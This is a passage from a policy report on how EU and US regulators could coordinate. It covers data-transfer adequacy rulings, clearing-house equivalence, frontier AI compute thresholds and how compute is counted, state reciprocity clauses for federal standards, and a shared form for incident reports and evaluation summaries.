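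Neither agreement was struck down because companies had broken the privacy principles. Even companies that had followed every principle lost their legal basis for transferring data. The court's 2020 judgment still allowed companies to fall back on standard contractual clauses, in which the sender and the recipient promise to protect the data. Companies that use these clauses must check whether the law in the destination country allows them to keep that promise, and stop the transfers if it does not.

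The Commission adopted the third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after President Biden had signed an executive order limiting surveillance and his administration had created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The court confirmed that the United States ensured adequate protection on the date of the Commission's decision, according to the IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025).

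Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
- The review court is not a tribunal previously established by law.
- US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.
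- The president can secretly update the purposes for which they collect it.

Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The Data Privacy Framework remained in force, with more than 3,700 participants.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision had described the commissioners as protected from such removal. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, asked the European Commission to assess the consequences of the ruling. Talus (2026) pointed out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that an independent supervisory authority is one of the key elements of adequacy under EU law.

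Schrems's organisation, noyb, went further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). It counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for an orderly withdrawal. It also argued that the review court is independent only under an executive order, which a president can change at any time. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (Propp and Swire, 2026) rejects the claim that the judgment brings down the system for surveillance complaints.

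Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they expected no practical effect. Duball quotes the American official in charge of the framework as saying that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. That reasonably answers whether the framework still works, but Talus asked about independence, which EU law treats separately. A ruling against Latombe might not settle that question either, because the General Court assessed the situation as it stood in July 2023. Schrems's team was already drafting another challenge in August.

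### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivatives trade and pays if one of them defaults. Until 2016 the EU did not recognise American clearing houses, and European firms that used them risked much higher capital requirements. The European Commission and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reached an agreement after "more than three years of discussion", according to the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016).

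The US and the EU disagreed mainly about initial margin, the collateral that a clearing house collects in case a trader defaults. For exchange-traded contracts, EU rules required enough to cover two days of price movements. US rules required enough to cover only one day but calculated it for each customer separately, whereas EU rules allowed customers' opposite positions to cancel out.

Neither method was always stricter. Suppose one day's margin is $1 per contract and two days' margin is about $1.41, since price risk grows roughly with the square root of time. If one customer has bet on a price rise with 100 contracts and another has bet on a fall with 80, the American method collects $180. The EU method can collect as little as $28, because the two positions offset each other, leaving only 20 contracts. If both customers have bet on a rise, the EU method collects about $255, while the American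 method still collects $180. A clearing house therefore could not satisfy both regulators simply by following the stricter rule.

Each side made concessions. The Commission agreed to treat the American regime as equivalent if clearing houses confirmed that their internal rules met certain conditions, including one on initial margin (National Law Review, *European Commission and CFTC Announce Harmonized Approach to CCPs*, 2016). American clearing houses could keep the one-day method for customers' positions but had to use two days for their members' own. In return, the CFTC agreed to accept compliance with certain EU rules in place of its own and to simplify registration for European clearing houses, according to Shearman & Sterling.

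The Commission's announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties (‘CCPs’) in USA*, overstated the decision's effect by promising "compliance with only one set of rules". American clearing houses had to meet extra conditions, and Massad (2016), in *Statement of CFTC Chairman Timothy Massad regarding Substituted Compliance Determination*, wrote only that European ones could meet "many" of the CFTC's rules by complying with the corresponding EU rules.

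The settlement is two separate decisions, and each regulator can withdraw its own. Both have a reason not to, because firms on each side use the other side's clearing houses. In 2019 the EU increased its powers over large foreign clearing houses despite American objections, but recognition continued.

### Conditions for durable recognition

Regulators in these cases spent more effort on checking each other's competence than on making their rules alike. The FDA assessed the Slovak inspectorate before relying on it, but did not ask Slovakia to copy FDA procedures. Checking takes more work when the other side has more authorities. For frontier AI, the EU would have to do most of it, because each American state with a frontier law has its own enforcers.

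A regulator that relies on a foreign approval needs to see the evidence behind it, even if the foreign regulator is competent. EASA could have learned from a certificate that the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, but not how little the FAA understood about the software. EASA had to study the design itself to find out what it had missed. The 1998 agreement dealt with part of this problem by requiring the parties to exchange information about how they supervised their laboratories and to protect trade secrets. An AI regulator would need access to a developer's test records as well as the foreign regulator's conclusion.

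Regulators also need a way to reduce their reliance on each other gradually. EASA could add checks to some projects while continuing to accept the FAA's work on others, and the 1998 agreement allowed a party to suspend a single laboratory. When the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, every participating company lost that route for data transfers on the same day. The Commission can narrow the current data decision, but a court that finds the whole decision unlawful can annul it.

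How long an arrangement lasts depends partly on the legal instrument each side uses. The FDA's reliance on foreign inspectors rests on a statute, so changing that law would take another act of Congress. Limits on US surveillance of Europeans rest largely on an executive order, which the next president can revoke. The Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal even though it was in a statute, so legislation makes an arrangement more durable but doesn't guarantee that it will last.

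Who can sue also matters. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so one citizen's lawsuit could end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. Few individuals would have a comparable interest in how a clearing house calculates margin. Recognition of a foreign AI regime might face challenges like Schrems's, since the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety.

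Four cases can't show that any of these conditions is sufficient, or how much each one matters. The clearing settlement probably owes as much to mutual commercial dependence as to its legal design. That dependence is less balanced in frontier AI, because most leading developers are American and the EU has few approvals of its own to offer in exchange.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aircraft regulators work from detailed, published standards that they have refined over decades of accidents and investigations. Even the handbook for dividing their work, the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, runs to 86 pages. Regulators have no agreed test for whether a frontier AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, and no agreed pass mark. The result can depend on how skilfully the tester prompts the model and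 which tools the model may use. If two laboratories disagree about a model, a regulator can't easily tell whether one was careless or they measured different things.

An approved aircraft design also stays largely fixed, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. AI developers may update a model or connect it to new tools soon after release, so an accepted test result can quickly become outdated. The 737 MAX crashes involved new software that had changed how the aircraft behaved, and they happened despite mature standards and experienced authorities. Frontier models are almost entirely software whose behaviour is hard to predict, so relying on another regulator's approval is riskier for them than it was for aircraft.

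The EU would also struggle to find an American partner. The federal government signed the 1998 agreement and runs both the FAA and the FDA, but the binding safety duties for frontier AI are in state laws, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. The Commission could recognise a state's regime by its own decision if EU law gave it that power, but California could not promise that the federal government would leave its law in place.

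## How can regulators coordinate model thresholds without sharing one number?

Regulators can keep different thresholds if they count training compute in the same way and tell one another which models their rules cover. A shared threshold would not ensure that they cover the same models, because two regulators can calculate different totals for the same model. Compute thresholds also miss some dangerous models, so regulators need a way to add models based on their capabilities.

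### What a threshold does

A threshold determines which developers must report to a regulator and meet the law's other requirements, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

The Commission uses compute anyway, for practical reasons. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve computing power in advance, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model.

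A compute threshold can cover narrow models and miss dangerous ones. One of the Commission's examples is a speech transcription model that can do only one job, though it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. CSIS quotes Governor Newsom's warning, when he vetoed California's SB 1047, that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

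A threshold that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork for harmless models, but one that is too high may let a dangerous model reach the public before any regulator has heard of it. This favours a fairly low threshold, with a procedure for developers to contest it and another for regulators to add smaller models.

### Where the lines are now

| Rule | Line | Other ways in or out |
|---|---|---|
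| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Guideline only; the legal test is whether the model is general |
| EU, systemic-risk model | 10²⁵ operations | Developers can contest the label; the Commission can designate models below the line |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | California's legislators dropped a route for adding smaller developers |
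| Michigan (bill) | $5 million of computing for one model and $100 million for all the developer's models in the past year | None based on operations |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations | Further criteria also apply |
| US federal framework | No compute line; a classified test of cyber capabilities | Developers take part voluntarily; open-weight models are reportedly exempt |

(Rules on outbound investment also contain compute lines, but they select transactions rather than models.)

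The EU's lower threshold is a rule of thumb. The Commission chose 10²³ operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters. The eight models it examined had between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

A model above the higher line is legally presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has crossed 10²⁵ operations or will do so. The developer can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Good safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative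 or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In California, by contrast, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot argue that a model above it should be exempt.

The US federal framework is the hardest to compare with the others because the National Security Agency (NSA) keeps its test secret. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The EU does not exempt open-weight models that pose systemic risk. A large open-weight model could therefore be subject to the EU's heaviest duties even though the US framework did not cover it.

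The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that participation is voluntary in name only. His evidence includes the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. The think tank opposes the administration, but both events are public. If Conner is right, American developers already face an unpublished federal threshold.

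### How to count the operations

Developers can estimate the training compute of most language models with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

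Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and well below California's.

The calculation above uses active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that total in the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ and place the model above California's line as well. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Its more general method counts the operations actually performed, which would give the lower figure.

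If the developer then uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behavior that earned a good score, the total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶. The model now exceeds California's threshold, because the state counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

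Even this leaves room for disagreement. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts rather than adjusting its parameters. Suppose the attempts used 5 × 10²⁵ of the 7 × 10²⁵ operations. They would almost certainly count in the EU, because the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developers discarded. California's rule names reinforcement learning but does not distinguish the attempts from the adjustments. A developer that left out the attempts would report 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that California's law did not apply.

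The Commission leaves out several other kinds of computing:

- safety tests and other diagnostic work that does not improve the model
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training separate models that score the main model's answers
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- training the larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one.

The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. For the model in the example, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. That whole range is well above the EU's threshold, so the margin of error creates no doubt about whether the EU's rules cover the model. The same estimate would not settle whether California's rules do.

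### How many models each line covers

The thresholds cover very different numbers of models. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. CSIS's May 2026 count, also based on Epoch AI data, included only about eighteen models above 10²⁵, three of them above 10²⁶.

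Other reports of Epoch AI's data from the same spring give different counts. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026) reported more than 30 models above 10²⁵, while another article from the same publisher counted 12 "notable" models in April. Both figures are second-hand, and the lower one may leave out less prominent models. The total has probably risen since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months.

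The three models in the top band were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model was not among them, but developers often keep their training figures secret, so a model's absence from a public list is poor evidence that it is small. Regulators therefore can't enforce a compute threshold from public estimates and have to rely on developers to declare their own totals.

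### Ways to coordinate

Four practices make compute thresholds less reliable. Developers can distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs. Other companies can fine-tune an existing model by training it further for their own purposes. Users can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power after training. Developers can also withhold their training figures. The table shows which forms of coordination would still work in each case.

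| Option | Distillation | Fine-tuning by another company | Heavy computing after training | Undisclosed training figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested tiers | No | Only if the original training counts | No | No |
| Common counting method | Partly, if developers name the parent model | Yes | No | Partly, since declared figures become comparable |
| Shared notifications | Partly, if the notice names the parent model | Yes, if the modifier has to notify | No | Yes, among regulators |
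| Capability triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testers give the model enough computing power | Yes, if testers can use the model |
| Joint designation | Yes, once a regulator notices the model | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if regulators have other evidence |
| Coverage by developer | Only for large developers | Only for large modifiers | Only for large developers | Mostly, since revenue is easier to check |
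| Synchronised updates | No | No | No | No |

**Nested tiers** require the least change. Any model above 10²⁶ operations is also above 10²⁵, so the existing thresholds are already nested. Regulators could agree to keep the tiers in order while each decides which duties apply at each tier. A developer whose model used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would know it had systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under California's frontier law. If it later crossed 10²⁶, it could build on the work it had already done for the EU.

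The ladder has gaps, though. A start-up with a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $200 million in revenue would have full duties in the EU but would be exempt from California's framework requirement. The US federal framework is not on the ladder, because a model could pass the NSA's cyber test without reaching any compute threshold.

**A common counting method** would make the ladder more dependable. Regulators could ask developers for the same itemised account of operations, with separate lines for initial training, fine-tuning, attempts during reinforcement learning, parameter adjustments and synthetic data. Each regulator would then add up the lines that its own law includes, so regulators would not need to agree on which operations count. Developers would measure only once, and the form could stay the same if a legislature changed whether reinforcement learning counts.

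The groundwork for such a method partly exists. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission (2025) ran a worldwide pool of experts on how to categorise general-purpose models, and one of their reports deals with training compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines also offer a second way to estimate compute, which regulators could use as a check. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Running at half their top speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 99 days to perform 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that ran them for that long but declared a third of that total would have to account for about two months of chip use.

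Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose another company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including a trillion generated by the larger model in the example. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating the private data takes about 4 × 10²³. The EU total is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, even if the small model has gained much of the larger one's skill. Counting the larger model's training would lift the total above 10²⁶, but it would do the same for every trivial model distilled from it. Naming the larger model in the itemised account is a better compromise, because regulators could then see which small models deserve a closer look.

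An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to CSIS. Legislators dropped the rule from the final text. CSIS thinks they saw that it would miss small, powerful models made with other techniques.

For fine-tuning, the main disagreement is over whose operations count. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the model in the example. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.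 The modifier's threshold in the example is therefore more than ten times lower if the original developer keeps its figure secret. Original developers could solve this by publishing a rough range for each model's training compute, which would reveal less than an exact figure.

California's total includes the original training run. On a literal reading, a company that makes a minor change to a covered model therefore has its own covered model, although the revenue test would exempt most of these companies from the heaviest duties. With a common method, the two regulators would at least have to notice that they treat the same modification differently.

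**Shared notifications** would reduce secrecy between regulators. A developer's notice to the Commission gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. The notice may arrive before training has finished, whereas California's transparency report comes only with the model's release. Developers could consent to the Commission passing the notice on, which would take them very little effort. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, as the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows. Other regulators could use a current list to see which models the EU had covered, even if it gave no figures, but it would not include models that developers keep off the EU market.

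### Triggers based on capability

Compute thresholds don't capture improvements made after training. A user can have a model write a hundred answers and pick the best, or let it reason for hours about one problem, without changing the training total. A capability trigger can account for these improvements if testers give the model as much computing power as a determined user would. It also works for distilled and fine-tuned models, because testers measure what a model can do regardless of how it acquired the ability.

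The EU and the US already have different kinds of capability triggers. Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model could therefore drop out of the category when competitors release better ones, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. A fixed test for a particular danger avoids this problem. The NSA's benchmark may be such a test, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the benchmark is secret.

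Capability triggers are also hard to apply, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the trigger, and no regulator has the staff to test every model that developers release. It makes sense to use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which ones have the heaviest duties. The EU's procedure for contesting the systemic-risk label comes close to this, except that the developer has to supply the evidence.

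**Joint designation**, in which several regulators decide together that a model belongs in the top tier, would go furthest, but few regulators have the legal power to do it. California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General propose rules for less well-resourced developers, but the legislature would have had to approve each extension, and the final law left the idea out. The June executive order in the Federal Register lets US agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but does not mention foreign regulators.

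Secrecy would be a problem even if the NSA wanted to help. When the Commission rejects a developer's arguments against the systemic-risk label, EU law entitles the developer to a hearing and access to its file. Similar rights would make it hard to designate a model based on a classified result that the developer could not see. It is more realistic for regulators to make parallel decisions, in which one warns the others that a small model has worrying abilities and each then examines it under its own law. The EU's scientific panel could treat a warning from abroad as a reason to issue an alert.

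Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. Regulators would find this easier to coordinate, because a company's revenue or spending on computing doesn't depend on how anyone counts reinforcement learning. A large developer would also remain covered if it distilled its own model, but the law would miss small companies with distilled models, which were the subject of Newsom's objection. California's law applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both a model test and a company-size test. Covering developers that meet either test would close more gaps, but it would also regulate some large companies with unremarkable models.

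### Changing the numbers together

None of these arrangements will last if governments change their thresholds without warning each other. The EU is under the most pressure to change its threshold, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can itself amend the threshold through a delegated act, and the AI Act obliges it to when technological change makes that necessary.

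An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. That order is risky because, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ first, the fifteen or so models in CSIS's middle band would lose the automatic presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have only the general criteria in the Act's annex for designating the dangerous ones.

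The EU and California would then use the same number but still not cover the same models, because California would still apply its revenue test and the two would still count differently. If the EU raised its threshold above California's, California would cover some models that the EU did not presume to be risky, and any regulator relying on the Commission's notifications would stop hearing about them.

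California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, to keep them in line with federal and international usage, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Commission could coordinate with California by publishing the evidence for its own review in time for this one, and both could give developers the same period of notice before changes take effect. Since developers plan their largest training runs well in advance, that period should be long enough that a model doesn't change category halfway through training.

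## Can one filing satisfy several regulators?

A developer can send the same facts to several regulators, but no regulator of frontier AI appears to accept another's filing in place of its own. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a clause that would let them accept federal filings, but none seems to have used it yet. No such clause links American and EU law. A shared incident form and summary of test results would save much of the duplicate work, and regulators could introduce both without a treaty.

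### How the state clauses work

All three clauses follow the procedure already outlined for Illinois, according to a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A state agency recognises a federal standard, a developer declares that it will follow the standard, and the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does.

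If a developer has made the declaration, any breach of the federal standard also violates state law, so voluntary guidance can become binding. For example, a federal agency might publish guidance asking developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours, and California might recognise it. A developer that had made the declaration and took 60 hours to report would then violate California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days. Developers that had made no declaration could ignore the guidance, and the others could withdraw their declarations to stop being bound by it.

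In California and New York, a developer can use the federal route only for incident reports. Illinois treats a developer that uses this route as compliant with its whole Act, and Morrison Foerster reads this as covering the safety framework and annual audit. The words "to the extent" probably limit that treatment to duties the federal standard also covers, so a developer would still have to file its disclosure statement.

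The Illinois clause offers more but is harder to use. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a federal standard qualifies only if it matches the state's rules on audits and catastrophic risk as well as incidents. A standard that covered only incidents could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, where developers could not use it even for incident reports.

The clauses also differ in how much choice they give officials. Agencies in California and New York "may" recognise a federal standard by regulation, and must revoke the regulation if the standard stops qualifying. The Illinois agency "shall" name at least one standard on its website, although the Act sets no deadline and there may be no suitable standard.

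In New York, a developer that uses the federal route must send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it files it. California and Illinois lack this safeguard, so they might have to rely on federal officials to tell them about incidents.

### Why no state has recognised a standard

Recognition was still only a possibility when Morrison Foerster compared the clauses on 1 September 2026. In May, the web page that leads to California's reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's new office had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

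The main obstacle is that the states have little federal regulation to recognise. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The White House's testing framework deals with access to models before release, and its text was still unpublished in October, so a state agency could hardly find it equivalent to its own law.

The states still had a reason to pass the clauses. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not say so, which lawyers call implied preemption. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make this less likely, because a developer could satisfy both governments by following the federal rule. The states would gain less from a similar clause for EU law, which cannot displace theirs.

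### What a transatlantic clause would need

On the American side, legislators would have to change the law, because all three clauses are limited to federal rules.

The Future of Life Institute notes that developers do not have to use the Code to show compliance with EU rules. A developer could therefore offer its California framework as evidence, but the AI Office would judge it case by case and has not promised to accept it.

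A transatlantic clause would also need New York's rule on copies, so that a developer would write one report and both the EU and California would receive it. Otherwise, a developer could report an incident to the EU without informing California, which would defeat the purpose of a reporting law.

Enforcement would be harder. If a breach of the Code became a breach of California law, the state's Attorney General would have to prove in an American court that a developer had breached a European code. The AI Office might interpret the same passage differently, or be negotiating with the developer over it. The clause would have to specify whose interpretation prevails.

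It would be simpler for each regulator to keep its own reporting duty and accept a common form. No regulator would then have to enforce another's rules.

### One cyber incident, four reports

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of one of its frontier models. The intruders have used the copy to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer has signed the EU's Code, and the model is on the market in the EU and all three states.

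The table draws on the state laws and two accounts of the Code. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the required contents.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday 6 March (five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach), or Wednesday 3 March (two days) if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
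| New York RAISE Act | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, whether it involved internal use of the model | Developer may amend the report |
| Illinois SB 315 | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same as New York | Developer may amend the report |
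| California SB 53 | Tuesday 16 March (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | Same as New York | Developer may amend the report |

If the attack is still putting lives at risk, all three states also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer should do this by telephone and file the form later.

The deadlines can start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If the developer had good evidence by 9 a.m. on the previous Friday, its New York and Illinois reports would be due on Monday morning, just as it confirmed the attack.

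These deadlines also suggest that a transatlantic equivalence test might have different results in different states. For a cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California could accept the Code's deadline, while New York and Illinois would probably have to insist on their own.

A common form for all four reports could have these parts:

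- **Core facts**, which every regulator receives: a shared incident number, the developer and model, the date, a short account of what happened, whether it involved internal use, and whether anyone is still in danger.
- **Legal grounds**, where the developer explains why the incident qualifies under each law.
- **Technical details** for the AI Office: the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause.
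- **A filing record** of which version each regulator received and what the developer withheld from it.

A developer that filed this form by Wednesday morning would meet every deadline in the table. It would probably not know the root cause by then, so the form should let it write "not yet known". The states accept amended reports and the Code requires updates, so the developer could add to the same form as the investigation continued. Regulators could build on an existing template. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a standard one for incidents involving general-purpose models, although the criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified.

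No form can resolve differences over which incidents developers must report. Suppose the intruders copied the weights but harmed nobody. The developer would still have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. But in the three states, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the AI Office could learn that a Californian company's most capable model had been stolen while the company had no duty to tell California's emergency office. To close this gap, the state would have to change its definition or persuade developers to send it the core facts voluntarily.

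### Making the EU's Model Reports readable elsewhere

Developers release models more often than they have serious incidents, so a common format for release documents could save more work than one for incident reports. Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report describes how they identified, analysed and reduced the model's risks.

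Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, proposes that every Model Report include a standard summary of the developer's evaluations. It would identify the following:

- the version of the model that the evaluators tested
- who the evaluators were and how much access they had, from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internal workings
- the elicitation methods, meaning the techniques they used to draw out the model's full abilities
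- the statistical tests they applied
- the hazards they covered and the known limits of their work.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own standard without ordering another. Developers could keep using different test methods, because only the summary format would be the same.

These details can change what a result means. Suppose a model solves a dangerous laboratory problem in 5 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably report a failure. If another evaluator allows 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Both reports would be accurate, but a foreign regulator could not compare them unless each stated the number of attempts.

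The proposal is good because regulators would have to agree only on what an evaluation report must contain. Each would still decide which risks to accept. The European summary could also be used in California, New York and Illinois, which already require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer could write the European summary first, then publish a version without the sensitive details.

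A single filing would not replace every local document, because the EU and US states differ over which risks developers must assess. The developer would need to report each hazard separately and add a short conclusion for each state. A foreign regulator would also need a copy, since developers send Model Reports to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. Developers that have not signed the EU's Code of Practice might not write a Model Report.

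Christoph expects the format to spread because it would cost developers less than separate paperwork for every country. He acknowledges that this argument works best for countries that import AI, since those that want to build it may prefer their own systems. US companies build most of the leading models, so Washington has little reason to adopt a European format just to save them money. The three states are more likely to adopt it because they already accept disclosures inside a developer's system card.

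Regulators could also help by publishing a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one law with its nearest counterpart in another. Faveri, Shank and colleagues found no official crosswalk between AI regimes (*Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, 2025). METR did part of this work by marking the passages in its sample safety framework that come from particular measures in the EU's Code. A developer could add similar marks for California's ten topics, but an official crosswalk would be more useful because the developer could rely on it in a dispute.

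### What reporting frameworks and standards can prove

Developers can also cite documents they prepared for international bodies. These can support a filing, but none of them shows that a particular frontier model is safe.

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. Faveri and colleagues count 49 further governments that support the process. The OECD runs the reporting framework for the process, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. Regulators can compare the published answers with a company's other filings, but the answers do not prove that the company's claims are true. They also describe its general practices rather than the test results for one model.

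The OECD questionnaire may still have some legal force in California. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and it does not limit this ban to documents the law requires. On a literal reading, a false answer to the OECD could violate California law unless the answer was reasonable and made in good faith.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, can provide stronger evidence because independent auditors certify companies against it. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting mistakes. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a regulator would first have to check that they include frontier model development. The standard also does not set how much risk is acceptable, so two certified developers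 could assess the same dangerous capability with equal care and still make opposite decisions about releasing a model. The certificate is therefore most useful for the parts of a safety framework that deal with internal governance.

European harmonised standards have the greatest legal effect. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the EU duties it covers. This presumption has no force outside the EU. The standards now in preparation mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. Christoph reports that the standards bodies sped up their work in October 2025 and aimed to publish by late 2026. Even then, frontier developers will need the Code or another way to show compliance.

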